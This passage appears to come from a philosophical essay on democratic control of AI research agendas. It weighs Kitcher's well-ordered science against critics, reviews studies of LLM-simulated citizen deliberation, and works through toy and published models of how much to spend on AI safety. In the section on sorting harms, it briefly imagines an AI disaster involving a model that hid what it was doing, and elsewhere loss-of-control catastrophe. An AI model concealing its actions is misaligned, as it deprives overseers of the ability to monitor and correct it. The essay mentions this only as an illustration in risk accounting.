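Keren's argument about property is a more direct challenge to public control of AI. People may use their own money as they like, within limits, and some want to spend it on research. Suppose a retired engineer uses her savings to study how crows solve puzzles. Informed citizens might prefer her to work on malaria, but no vote, real or imagined, gives them the right to redirect her. Utilitarians could also defend her freedom, since people may pay for more valuable research if they can choose the topic.

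Companies and investors pay for much of AI research, so they could make the same argument. But unlike the engineer's crows, AI research may endanger other people. Owning a car doesn't give me the right to test its brakes on a crowded street. Keren himself says owners decide "within certain constraints".

Suppose everyone who invests in an AI project knowingly accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will help someone start an epidemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, and almost all the victims would be people nobody had asked about the risk. Investors who agree to risk their own money can't consent on behalf of those victims.

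As Mattarollo explains, Dewey called a transaction private if it affects only the people who take part in it, and public if its consequences reach others. People who realise that those consequences affect them, and who share an interest in controlling them, form a public. By this test, a privately owned laboratory does public research when it trains a model that could help to design a pathogen, whereas training a chatbot to write a client's advertisements is mostly private.

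If every small risk required consent, we would all have to stop driving. Whether a risk needs consent depends on how large it is, whether the people who bear it also stand to benefit, and whether anyone could compensate them. No company could compensate the victims of a disaster that killed millions. But advanced AI might also bring large medical benefits to the people it puts at risk, and some of them would probably accept that risk. A company that would profit from their acceptance shouldn't be the one to judge whether they would accept.

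The right to spend one's own money on research doesn't cover research that exposes other people to serious danger without their agreement. Those people can demand that a company stop or pay for precautions, much as neighbours can demand that a chemical plant install filters. This could justify making AI companies do safety research on their own systems, but not making them study malaria. Kitcher's ideal applies to the whole research agenda, including the harmless parts. The property argument still has force for harmless research, although a government could use taxes to fund the work that private funders neglect.

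Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, draws a similar line. He imagines a town, 80 percent Catholic and 10 percent Muslim, whose residents vote on every new building. If the Muslims wanted to buy land for a mosque, they would probably lose the vote. For the same reason, he opposes letting a majority ban an AI product that a minority likes. But he thinks citizens have a democratic claim to control catastrophic risks they never agreed to, just as they should control whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons.

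The distinction between products and dangers is harder to apply to research, because the same work can lead to both. A more capable model of biology might help one person design an antibiotic and another design a weapon. Someone has to judge whether the danger is serious enough to override the owner's choice, and the owner is badly placed to do so. This seems to me the best argument for giving the public a role even in privately funded AI research.

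Kitcher would limit some research because of what it might find. Carnegie Council's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* describes his example of a very unequal society in which a study concludes that the people at the bottom are naturally inferior. Because such a finding would make their position worse, he thinks there can be legitimate reasons to prevent the inquiry. Publishing the recipe for a dangerous model could also harm people, even if the experiments behind it hurt nobody. But banning the recipe keeps a tool out of dangerous hands. We would need to trust a censor much more to let them ban the study, because that would keep everyone from learning something about their own society.

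### Longino's challenge

The philosopher Helen Longino reviewed Kitcher's 2001 book sympathetically, but she noted that private companies were funding more and more research and asked on what grounds well-ordered science could apply to it. Kitcher found the question "somewhat peculiar". He replied that anyone committed to the ideal should strenuously resist the privatization of research. His complaint about paymasters also applies to companies, since they spend more on research into obesity and hair loss than on a tuberculosis vaccine. He thought it a strength of his ideal that, by its standards, leaving research to the market is a disaster.

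This won't satisfy anyone who doubts that the ideal applies to private money, because Kitcher assumes that it does. He also assumes that companies will choose differently from informed citizens, which is only partly plausible for AI. Masley points out that about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, so companies are providing something many people want. But companies have less reason to consider people who can't pay, or people who might be harmed without being customers.

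Kitcher and Longino disagreed more deeply about what scientists can tell the public. Longino thinks that several adequate accounts of the same thing can contradict each other. Kitcher accepts that there are many useful ways to represent the world and no complete one, but he insists that the accurate ones are consistent with each other. The conflict between Niels Bohr's model of the atom and classical electromagnetic theory, for example, spurred physicists to do more research. In *The Third Way*, Kitcher (2002) calls Longino's version of pluralism unclear and unmotivated.

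Kitcher and Longino's dispute affects what the deliberators would hear about AI. One researcher might describe a chatbot as a system that predicts text and another as an agent with goals, so they might recommend different safety research. If Kitcher is right, the tutors can say that more evidence should resolve any contradiction between the two accounts. If Longino is right, both accounts might remain adequate, and the deliberators would have to choose an agenda without a single agreed description of the technology.

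### A check on our own judgment

Keren would keep the imagined deliberation, but only as a way to check for mistakes. He doubts that any procedure, whether a real vote or a committee of scientists or philosophers, can identify the right agenda. He thinks we have to admit our moral uncertainty and try to reduce it, and that imagining the deliberation can help. If informed people who cared about each other would reject an agenda, something may have gone wrong with the institutions that chose it. If they would reject our own view, we may have forgotten someone's interests or given too much weight to our own.

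Suppose the director of an AI laboratory is content to spend 6 percent of its research compute on safety. She imagines defending this figure to a cancer patient, who wants new drugs quickly, and to a parent in a poor country, who would share the risk of an accident but might wait years for any benefit. If she can't think of anything to say to the parent, she should reconsider. She might still decide that 6 percent is right, but on Kitcher's view she would be wrong if the imagined deliberators would have chosen 15 percent.

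I find Keren's version easier to defend, because a check on our judgment doesn't have to define what is right or override anyone's property rights. But the check is also easier to pass, because the director carries out the whole exercise in her head, so the critics she imagines can raise only the objections she thinks of.

### What real participation adds

Readers of Dewey object to the imaginary public itself. Brown complains that Kitcher would let an elite rule, provided it got the right results. This complaint reflects a tension Brown sees in Kitcher's 2011 book. Kitcher says there that democracy is more than votes and elections, but his alternative to vulgar democracy is an ideal conversation that obviously can't take place, rather than real procedures that work better than ours.

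Mattarollo agrees, although Kitcher cites Dewey as an inspiration. Dewey saw democracy as a way of living in which people communicate, discover the problems they share and work on them together. He thought democratic ends required democratic means. Mattarollo would therefore replace Kitcher's ideal deliberators with a Deweyan public of real people who organise to control the research that affects them.

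He also draws on a 2004 review by Mark Brown, who is not the Brown quoted above. Mark Brown thinks Kitcher is more interested in what a government can do for the public than in what the public can do through its government. He argues that citizens learn together when they actually deliberate, and that imagined deliberation can't produce this learning.

Suppose an AI company uses a language model to simulate ten thousand informed citizens, follows their advice and happens to get the research agenda right. Under Kitcher's outcome test, the company has done nothing wrong. But nobody outside the company could challenge the simulation or make the company follow the next one. This should worry even someone who cares only about results, because the company may not get the agenda right next year.

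However, participation also has a gap, because Dewey's public consists of people who recognise that something affects them, and people who haven't been born can't do that. Kitcher's imagined conversation includes them as equals. Since an AI catastrophe could harm future generations, even a committed Deweyan needs some way of imagining what they would say.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want users, the workers who label data, experts from other fields and people affected by AI to help set its research goals. They argue that outsiders can spot problems that experts miss, and that decisions about a technology need to be justified to the people who live with it. They doubt that an emphasis on profit will lead to the most useful products, and they cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count artificial general intelligence as achieved only once OpenAI had systems that could generate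 at least $100 billion in profits. They also want computing power spread more evenly across different goals and approaches.

Masley is wary of making AI models themselves more democratic. He thinks a model that reflected the average American's opinions would give uncertain answers about evolution, and he would prefer communities with different values to have powerful models of their own. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also want variety, but they stress that few groups can afford the computing power for advanced research. That is a serious difficulty for Masley's solution, since communities without the money couldn't build powerful models even if they were free to.

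Real participation is also difficult to organise. Masley quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, describes Google's attempt to set up an outside ethics board. The board had nine members and no legal power to block a technology. Campaigners objected to one member, the president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, because of her past remarks about gay and transgender people. According to Suleyman, three other members stepped down, she eventually left too, and the board collapsed within a week after taking two years to arrange. Kitcher's imagined deliberation avoids this kind of breakdown because he stipulates that the participants respect one another.

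## Can anyone know what the imagined deliberators would choose?

Kitcher can stipulate that his deliberators respect one another but not what they would decide, so anyone who wants to judge a research agenda by his ideal has to work that out. In *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, the philosopher Cristian Larroulet Philippi (2019) argues that nobody can. If he is right, governments and companies have nothing to compare their agendas with.

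### An answer or a procedure?

Larroulet Philippi distinguishes ideal-answers, which answer a question, from ideal-procedures, which describe a procedure for answering it. John Rawls's theory of justice is an example of an ideal-answer. Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society and argued for the principles he thought they would choose. Once we know the principles, we can forget about the choosers and might even defend the principles on other grounds. Democracy can serve as an ideal-procedure. If the question is who should govern, a democrat describes free, regular elections in which every adult has one vote. Nobody can deduce the winner from that description, so the country has to hold the election.

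Larroulet Philippi reads Kitcher's ideal for the research agenda as an ideal-answer, because only the outcome of the deliberation counts. Kitcher does treat deliberation as something to imitate in some passages of his 2011 book, but those concern simpler matters, such as rules for experiments on animals. People can follow a procedure without knowing its result, but an ideal-answer can guide them only if they know the answer.

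Kitcher replied to Longino that readers confuse his ideal with the means of reaching it. That doesn't answer Larroulet Philippi, who accepts that the two are different but objects that nobody can say what the ideal is.

Rawls knew that the choices of imagined people are hard to predict, so he made his deliberators as predictable as he could. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their own circumstances from them. They are self-interested, all want the same basic goods, and pick from a short list of principles. These constraints let Rawls treat their choice as a problem in decision theory. Philosophers still dispute whether the deliberators would pick the principles he said they would.

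Kitcher makes none of these simplifications. His deliberators bring every perspective in the human population, including those of people not yet born, and they want different things. They have to decide which of all possible projects to support and how much each should get, rather than choose from a short list. Even with only ten lines of research and a budget divided into ten equal parts, there are 92,378 possible agendas. Kitcher's examples are often single decisions, such as whether to fund the Human Genome Project, which makes the task look easier than it is.

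Larroulet Philippi considers using real groups, called mini-publics, to find out what the imagined deliberators would decide, but rejects the idea because such a group would have to reproduce Kitcher's conditions reasonably well. Its members would need a broad understanding of the available research and a commitment to promoting each other's wishes, and together they would have to represent everyone the research could affect, now or later. A mini-public might still make good decisions, but they wouldn't be strong evidence of what the imagined deliberators would decide.

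Magnus raises a deeper worry that there may be no answer to discover. What people find interesting depends on the order in which they hear things, and even on whether the room is warm or they have had lunch. Kitcher's imagined deliberation has no specified order or setting, so nothing settles which questions would interest the deliberators. Magnus thinks practical concerns are more stable, since anyone who eats bananas can see why banana blight matters. That should make AI an easier case than cosmology. But order could affect practical choices too. Deliberators who hear first from a cancer patient may see a warning about catastrophe as an obstacle to a cure, while those who hear the warning first may see the cure as an excuse for taking reckless risks.

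### The fair-share principle

Kitcher admits that the deliberators' decisions are often hard to predict, but he claims to know one of their conclusions. They would endorse the fair-share principle, under which researchers study each disease in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving aside how tractable it is. For example, Reiss and Kitcher (2009) say in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science* that if a respiratory infection causes twice the burden of a type of cancer, and the approaches to both are about equally promising, the infection should get about twice the money.

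The principle is a response to the 10/90 gap in health research. Reiss and Kitcher report global figures for 2001 that measure disease burden in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to early death or disability. Funders spent about $6 on malaria research for each DALY that malaria caused, compared with about $102 for diabetes. Malaria research received $288 million, but would have received about $3.3 billion if funding had been proportional to disease burden.

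Reiss and Kitcher blame the market for much of the gap. They cite an estimate that a new drug costs about $800 million to develop. Leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, killed about 51,000 people in 2002. Each would have had to pay more than $15,000 to cover that cost, but almost nine in ten people with the disease live on less than $2 a day.

This seems unjust, but that doesn't show that the deliberators would adopt the fair-share principle in particular. Larroulet Philippi points out that they might prefer to help the people who are worst off. *On the unfairness of the “fair-share principle” for health research* (Wang 2025) shows how much difference this could make. In 2019, back and neck pain caused 3.37 percent of the world's DALYs, while malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8 percent. If the problems were equally tractable, the fair-share principle would give the two groups almost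 equal funding, although a typical case of malaria is far worse for the patient than typical back pain. Wang discusses Joseph Millum's proposal to give severe conditions extra weight, but Millum leaves open how much.

The deliberators could also disagree about how much to spend on diseases that are hard to study. Suppose two diseases cause the same suffering, but a dollar spent on the easier one achieves ten times as much, no matter how much has already been spent. The deliberators have $110 million. If they care only about total results, they will give everything to the easier disease. If they think patients have an equal claim to researchers' efforts, they will give each disease $55 million. If they think patients have an equal claim to results, they will give the harder disease $100 million and the easier one $10 million. Larroulet Philippi thinks the two equal-claim views are at least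 plausible, because many societies give people an equal claim to health care whatever their treatment costs, and nobody deserves to have the disease that is harder to study.

We can't tell from Kitcher's description of the deliberators which of these principles they would choose. Reiss and Kitcher insist on the fair-share principle whether or not one accepts the deliberative account of the common good. They seem surer of the principle than of the deliberation, so their support for it is poor evidence that anyone can predict what the deliberation would conclude.

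The principle also applies only to medicine. To build a complete agenda, the deliberators would have to compare health with education and cosmology, and there is no unit like the DALY that covers all three. Larroulet Philippi adds that Kitcher can't use well-being as the unit, because he rejects any objective account of it.

### A fair share for AI risks

A fair-share principle for AI might divide safety funding among risks in proportion to their expected harm, meaning the probability of each harm multiplied by its size. This has some appeal because it would stop funders from neglecting a danger just because its likely victims are poor or aren't customers of an AI company, and it would let funders compare everyday harms with catastrophes.

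A health funder can start from records of how many people died of malaria last year, but no such records exist for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Suppose that over ten years errors by medical AI systems will kill 100,000 people, that a catastrophe in which people lose control of an AI system would kill a billion, and that money for preventing the two is divided in proportion to expected deaths. If the catastrophe has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in that time, its expected toll is 10,000 deaths and preventing it gets 9 percent of the money. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected toll is 10 million deaths and preventing it gets 99 percent. These numbers are invented, but people who agree on how to divide the money could easily disagree this much about the chance of a catastrophe, and would then propose very different budgets.

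Sorting the harms would also be difficult. Wang explains that the main study of the global disease burden assigns each death to a single cause, so when someone dies with both HIV and tuberculosis, the death counts as an HIV death. An AI disaster might involve a criminal, a careless company and a model that hid what it was doing. The money could go to security, regulation or interpretability, depending on which gets the blame. One line of research can also reduce several risks, just as a tobacco tax prevents both heart disease and lung cancer, so a funder who knows the size of each risk still doesn't know what to fund.

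The biggest difficulty is tractability. Kitcher's 2011 wording sets it aside, and the 2009 version applies only insofar as the diseases seem "comparably tractable". This is a reasonable simplification for malaria and cancer, because researchers have promising approaches to both. But the tractability of safety research is one of the central disputes about AI. Some researchers expect to develop methods on today's models and improve them as the models advance. Others fear that the methods will fail on more capable systems, when it is too late to find better ones. Two people could agree on the probability of every catastrophe and still disagree about whether another billion dollars for safety would prevent any of them, and a principle that leaves out tractability can't settle that disagreement.

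Nor would this principle show a funder how to divide money between safety and capabilities research. Extending it to count the harm that more capable systems might relieve, such as deaths from diseases they could help cure, wouldn't be enough. Capabilities research can increase the risks that safety researchers are trying to reduce, whereas malaria research doesn't normally spread malaria. The amount of harm would therefore depend on how the money had been divided, so the funder couldn't simply measure the harm first and divide the money afterwards.

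### Can an unknown ideal still help?

Kitcher argues in defence that reformers need some idea of where they want to go, or their efforts will be "leaps in the dark". Larroulet Philippi answers with an argument from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who criticises theories that concentrate on a perfect end state in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Sen argues that we can often recognise an improvement without knowing what would be perfect. For example, we can see that a society becomes more just when it reduces discrimination against women, even if we have no complete theory of the just society.

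Sen also argues that knowing the ideal wouldn't be enough. Suppose we learned that the ideal agenda gives 15 percent of research funding to AI safety and 10 percent to new antibiotics. One government gives 12 percent to safety and 4 percent to antibiotics, and another gives 8 percent and 9 percent. The second is closer if we add up the shortfalls, but the first may be better if safety matters more. We would still need a way to compare imperfect agendas, and if we had one, we might not need to know the ideal.

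Sen's approach works well for the 10/90 gap. More money for malaria looks like an improvement whether we apply the fair-share principle, give priority to the worst off, or think each patient has a claim to equal effort. The approach works less well for AI, because giving safety a larger share of research usually takes something from patients or customers, and people who disagree about the forecasts will disagree about whether the trade is an improvement. Some cases are still clear. If three companies are each paying a team to build the same test for dangerous biological knowledge, they could share one test and put the other two teams on something new.

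Magnus would keep the ideal as a guide. Even if the deliberation has no definite result, imagining it draws attention to features that make an agenda better or worse. We can object when research on a mild problem that affects a few people crowds out research on a severe problem that affects many, when the results are likely to be used harmfully, or when researchers ignore effects that the wider community cares about. We can also ask whether central or decentralised funding would better support the projects people care about. Keren similarly proposes using the imagined deliberation to check our own judgment.

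The ideal may be most useful for ruling out research agendas. If every principle that informed people might plausibly adopt counts against an agenda, we can reject it without knowing which principle they would choose. We could probably reject an agenda with heavy funding for making AI systems more powerful and none for making them safe. Someone who thought safety research was hopeless might accept the lack of safety funding, but it would be strange for them to accept the heavy funding for more powerful systems unless they also thought the danger was small. We could probably also reject an agenda that gave up all medical uses of AI to reduce a tiny risk, because patients could reasonably object.

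The test still leaves a wide range of agendas open. If a company spends 6 percent of its research compute on safety, the test can't settle whether it should spend 3 percent or 20, because informed people with different forecasts could defend either figure. The test is good for identifying extreme neglect, which is what Kitcher found in medicine, but the dispute about AI is mostly about the middle of the range.

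### Could AI systems supply the answer?

If people can't work out what the deliberators would choose, perhaps a computer could simulate the deliberation. A language model can play thousands of people, such as a pharmacist or a bus driver, and simulate their arguments at little cost. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such simulations resemble a real public.

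In one study, researchers gave a model 640 profiles of imaginary Koreans and had it answer as each one, choosing between two positions on eight policy questions from national surveys. Within demographic groups, the simulated answers differed from the real ones by an average of 29 percentage points. Nearly all the simulated citizens preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, while only 61 percent of real people did. The model was also no better than chance at predicting which groups would favour a position more than others. It got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, and the rest were ties.

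The researchers then had the simulated citizens debate in groups of six. Between 35 and 50 percent of the citizens changed sides, and other models rated the exchanges as respectful and increasingly responsive. To test whether the citizens were persuading each other, the researchers reran the debates without letting them see what the others wrote. In five of the six models tested, the groups' final positions were nearly the same as before, meaning that much of the apparent persuasion did not depend on what other citizens wrote.

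In a harder test, Jang and colleagues simulated a real 2017 deliberation in which South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0 percent at first, 59.3 percent after they had studied the arguments, and 59.2 percent after a three-day session. The researchers built 498 agents from survey records of real people. The agents' initial support ranged from 29 to 89 percent depending on the model, and after the simulated debates a majority opposed resuming in all six models. Yet every model, when asked directly, correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming.

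The simulated debates were much simpler than the real session, which had expert presentations and moderators, and each agent had only a few facts about the person it represented. Better simulations may well be more accurate. But Jang and colleagues could find the errors only because a real panel had met. Kitcher's deliberators are imaginary, so nobody can check a simulation of them this way, and even a perfect copy of a real panel would fall short of his conditions. Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to bring out arguments that people can then examine, though they couldn't test this directly. Such debates might help a laboratory director who would otherwise consider only the objections she thinks of herself.

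Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that people should still decide which questions science pursues, even if an AI system could predict what informed citizens would want. If a computer could predict an election with certainty, a country still couldn't skip the vote and install the predicted winner, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. They think choices about what science should study get their authority in the same way.

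Heidari and Mohseni accept that AI systems can propose research agendas and that communities can delegate routine choices. But they want people to set the standards for judging the proposals, to adopt a proposal only for reasons they can state, and to keep real power to reject it. They cite Kitcher for the view that deliberation settles what is significant, but they turn his ideal into a procedure. If they are right, being unable to predict what the deliberators would choose matters less, because even a correct prediction couldn't authorise an agenda. Like Dewey's view, theirs has difficulty with future people.

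A system could also involve real people without asking them to attend every discussion. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, interview each participant and then have an AI agent argue on that person's behalf. In their first test, agents for simulated people wrote rules for groups of AI systems, but they agreed as soon as the process allowed. The researchers therefore switched the task to dividing a budget among four priorities, where more for one means less for another.

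In almost 6,000 of these budget discussions, the simulated people got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on one particular model also had more influence. The researchers measured how much of the final budget matched each person's preferred budget. For example, someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent would have an 80 percent match with an equal split. In a follow-up experiment, people's preferred budgets matched their own group's result about 6 points better than the results of groups in which they had no agent. Each extra ten words per message added about 0.36 points, so telling an agent to write 100 words instead of 10 would gain roughly 3 points, or half the benefit of having an agent there. That much influence for longer messages seems hard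 to justify.

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 people in the United States. Each tried three methods: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the budget. On a ten-point scale, average satisfaction was 7.6 for joining in, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. Participants rated the first two about equally fair. They also changed their preferred budgets almost as much after sending an agent (13.9 points on average) as after joining in (15.4 points), so having a representative didn't stop them from reconsidering.

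These results are encouraging evidence that people would accept such a system, but satisfaction and perceived fairness don't show that the budgets were good or that they matched what better-informed people would have chosen. No participant deliberated with another person. Four in five were at least moderately worried about manipulation, and the earlier experiments suggest they had reason to be.

The study also had no question about how to divide research between capabilities and safety. The closest topic was AI in biology, where the priorities were holding developers responsible for bioweapons, giving scientists freedom, finding new treatments and tightly restricting the use of AI. Participants could say how much each priority mattered to them, but the one-line descriptions gave no estimate of what the money would achieve.

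## Is it enough for citizens to supply the values and researchers the forecasts?

Citizens may not need to know what research money will achieve. They could decide what they want and how much of one thing they would give up for another, and leave researchers to work out how to achieve those goals.

Kitcher's 2001 procedure separates supplying values from forecasting, but his deliberators are imaginary. In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), his chapter in Mansbridge's *Deliberative Systems*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano has real citizens supply the values. This avoids Larroulet Philippi's objection to Kitcher, because a country can count real votes.

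### Aims for citizens, means for experts

Christiano thinks citizens are "in the driver's seat" if they choose their society's basic aims. These are the things they value for their own sake, the trade-offs between them, and any limits on what the state may do to achieve them. Parties offer packages of aims, citizens vote for the package they prefer, and legislators bargain over the result. Experts and officials then look for policies that would achieve those aims. For example, parties could differ over how much risk of an AI disaster to accept for faster medical progress, and citizens could choose between them without knowing what interpretability is.

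The usual objection to giving the public this much control is that most people don't know enough. The economist Anthony Downs argued that one vote has so little effect on an election that a self-interested citizen has no reason to study policy. Pincione and Teson go further and argue that democracies ignore the best available science. They cite most Americans' support for minimum wages and trade protection, which they think economics has shown to be harmful. Christiano replies that economists disagree about both policies, but he accepts that most people can't master the details of policy, because they have jobs and families and are entitled to some rest.

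Christiano answers that choosing aims requires knowledge people acquire anyway. A woman who has nursed her father through cancer has learned something about what another year of life is worth and what people will risk to get it. He also thinks scientific theories reflect the interests of particular groups much less than aims do. So people have more reason to insist on an equal vote about aims than about whether a method of supervising AI models works.

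Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values Only Voting* (2017) points out that this limits what voters may decide without limiting what the government may do. Officials could follow their own aims and present the result as a technical necessity. Christiano recognises this danger and suggests four things that can reduce it:

- Solidarity. Members of a party or a patients' group share aims, so they can trust their own experts even when they can't follow everything the experts say.
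- Overlapping understanding. An interpretability researcher can explain her results to a policy analyst who knows some machine learning, the analyst can explain them to a legislator, and the legislator can explain them to voters. Each translation loses some detail, but voters may still learn whether a policy is working.
- Competition. Each party has an incentive to expose the other's bad science.
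- Sanctions. An economist who defends a hopeless policy loses the respect of colleagues, politicians stop consulting her, and voters can throw out the party that listened to her.

Together these let the expert community filter out theories that have little support among experts. Politicians may act on any theory that remains, even if they couldn't explain why it is better than its rivals. Citizens also influence what the experts study, because parties and associations attract researchers and draw their attention to problems that outsiders miss. In a footnote, Christiano says this is very far from the vulgar democracy that Kitcher criticises.

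This is a good answer to the complaint about competence. It works best when experts mostly agree, because it then hardly matters that voters can't follow the reasoning. AI research is a harder case for two reasons. First, Christiano warns that when one group funds the experts, their work is likely to reflect that group's interests, and AI companies employ many of the people who know most about advanced models. A rival party's experts can't easily check a forecast about a model that only the company's staff can examine. Second, even if every expert were independent, several incompatible forecasts could get through the filter, and Christiano admits that the choice among them can be largely arbitrary.

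### A toy model of the safety share

A toy model can show how much this arbitrary choice might matter. The model is the author's own, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose a country gives a share s of its AI research budget to safety research and the rest to capabilities research. The value of the outcome is

b(1 − s) − L × p × exp(−ks)

The first term is the benefit of capabilities research, which would be b if such research received the whole budget. The second is the expected loss from a catastrophe. L is how bad the catastrophe would be, p is its probability if nobody does safety research, and k is the yield of safety research.

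Because of the exponential, each equal increase in safety spending removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. Suppose p is 10 percent. If k is 10, spending a tenth of the budget on safety cuts the risk to 3.7 percent, and spending another tenth cuts it to 1.4 percent. If k is 0.1, spending the entire budget on safety cuts the risk only to 9 percent.

In Christiano's division of labour, citizens would choose b and L, which express how much they care about each outcome, and experts would estimate p and k.

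To find the best share, imagine moving a little money from capabilities to safety. For each unit moved, the country loses b in benefits and avoids an expected loss of L × p × k × exp(−ks). It should keep moving money until the two are equal, which happens at

s* = ln(Lpk/b)/k

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Safety research should get nothing if the formula gives a number below 0, and everything if it gives a number above 1.

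Let b be 1, L be 50 and p be 0.1. The catastrophe is then fifty times as bad as the full benefit of capabilities research is good. For each of four values of k, the table shows the best safety share, the risk that remains, and how the share changes if citizens think the catastrophe is only half as bad.

| Yield of safety research (k) | Best safety share, L = 50 | Remaining risk, L = 50 | Best safety share, L = 25 |
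|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 1.4% | 80% |
| 10 | 39% | 0.2% | 32% |
| 20 | 23% | 0.1% | 20% |

As safety research becomes more effective (as k rises), the best share of the money to spend on it rises and then falls. When safety research barely works, money spent on it is wasted. When it works moderately well, the country needs a lot of it. When it works very well, a small amount removes most of the danger, and the rest of the money can go to capabilities.

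Two people can both want to cut safety spending for opposite reasons, one because the research seems hopeless and the other because it seems so productive that a little is enough. Evidence that safety research is productive could therefore be a reason to spend either more or less on it.

The forecast can matter more than the values. At a yield of 10, halving L moves the best share for safety research from 39 to 32 percent, while doubling k moves it to 23 percent. To reach 23 percent by changing only their values, citizens would have to think the catastrophe was a fifth as bad. At a yield of 0.1, even doubling L would leave safety research with nothing. But large differences in values can matter as much as large differences in forecasts. If k is 2, someone who sets L at 5 would give safety research nothing, while someone who sets L at 50 would give it everything.

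Suppose one group of experts thinks k is 10 and another thinks it is 20. With L at 50, they favour safety shares of 39 and 23 percent. If the country currently spends 5 percent, both groups want a large increase, so the citizens' values are enough to settle that there should be one. Suppose instead that one group thinks k is 0.1 and the other thinks it is 2. With the same values, the first group now favours no safety research and the second favours funding only safety research. If both groups pass Christiano's filter, a minister is free to listen to either, and her choice will largely determine the agenda. She might even choose the agenda first and then look for a respectable forecast to support it.

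The minister could mix the forecasts. If she gives equal weight to a yield of 0.1 and a yield of 10, the best share is about 35 percent. If she gives the higher yield a one-in-ten chance, the best share is about 22 percent. Mixing avoids the most extreme results, but someone still has to choose the weights, and that requires another forecast, about which experts are probably right.

Citizens' values are enough to settle the choice only when the same agenda is best under every rival forecast. Otherwise, whoever picks the forecast makes the decision, even if the citizens agree completely about what they want.

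The model assumes that capabilities research has no diminishing returns, which makes extreme answers more likely than they should be. It also assumes that safety research never makes systems more capable and that all safety research has the same yield. Finally, it assumes that research takes no time, although a method that arrives a year after a catastrophe is too late to prevent it.

The model's most serious omission is the effect of capabilities research on the danger. Suppose the risk is proportional to capabilities spending, so that a country that does no capabilities research faces no risk. With L at 50 and k at 0.1, the best safety share then jumps from zero to the whole budget, even though safety research works no better than before. The money helps only because it isn't spent on capabilities research, and the country would do just as well not to spend it at all. A model that corrected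 all these omissions would be more realistic, but it would need more forecasts, so its answer would depend even more on who supplied them.

### Jones's estimate of what to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the economist Charles Jones uses a similar model and bases some of its numbers on real data. He estimates the value of avoiding a catastrophe from what Americans will pay to avoid death.

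US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety policies. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not a price at which anyone could buy a life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. By the same arithmetic, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But the payment protects perhaps forty more years of life, and people could spread it over a decade or two.

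Jones finds the Covid-19 pandemic a suggestive comparison. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting their economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. He concedes that the analogy has many limits and that few people think 4 percent was the ideal amount.

In Jones's model, a typical person divides her income between ordinary consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Spending lowers the risk along the same kind of curve as in the toy model, except that no amount of spending can remove all of it. Jones starts with a risk of 1 percent. He considers this conservative, because a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers found a median estimate of 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a year's GDP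 would remove a quarter of it. He gives no weight to future generations.

Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, or about $13,000 a year for each American. This would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The optimal spending is so high because the people paying are protecting their own lives, which they value at about 180 times what they consume in a year.

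Jones then changes one assumption at a time. Halving the risk lowers the best amount to 8.3 percent of GDP. Halving the value people place on their lives has the same effect, because the model multiplies the risk by the value of what would be lost, as the toy model does with p and L. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present population, the best amount rises to 29.5 percent. So values make a large difference in Jones's model.

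How much people should spend also depends heavily on how effective the spending is. As in the toy model, the amount rises and then falls as effectiveness increases. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk, people should spend nothing. They should spend 7.2 percent of GDP a year if it would remove a fifth, 15.8 percent if it would remove half, and 12.5 percent if it would remove four-fifths.

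Because nobody knows the true numbers, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges. The initial risk was between 0 and 2 percent, for example, and the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate was between 0 and 99 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations but zero in a third of them, mostly when the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. When he raised the upper limit on the risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the best amount was still zero in 13 percent of the simulations.

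This is a strong argument against the view that only concern for people in the distant future could justify spending heavily on AI risk. It also shows that people with quite different forecasts can agree that spending should rise. But the 65 percent is a share of simulations, not the probability that heavy spending is right. It depends on the ranges Jones chose, and he didn't base the range for effectiveness on any evidence about how well safety research works. Someone who thought low effectiveness was much more likely would get zero more often. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones told Stanford's business school he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

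The $10 million figure reflects how people trade money for safety before any tutoring or deliberation, and mostly when the dangers are small and familiar, so it isn't quite what Christiano or Kitcher would want from citizens either. Informed citizens might pay much more to prevent everyone from dying at once than to prevent the same number of separate deaths, or they might prefer to spend some of the money on diseases that are killing people now.

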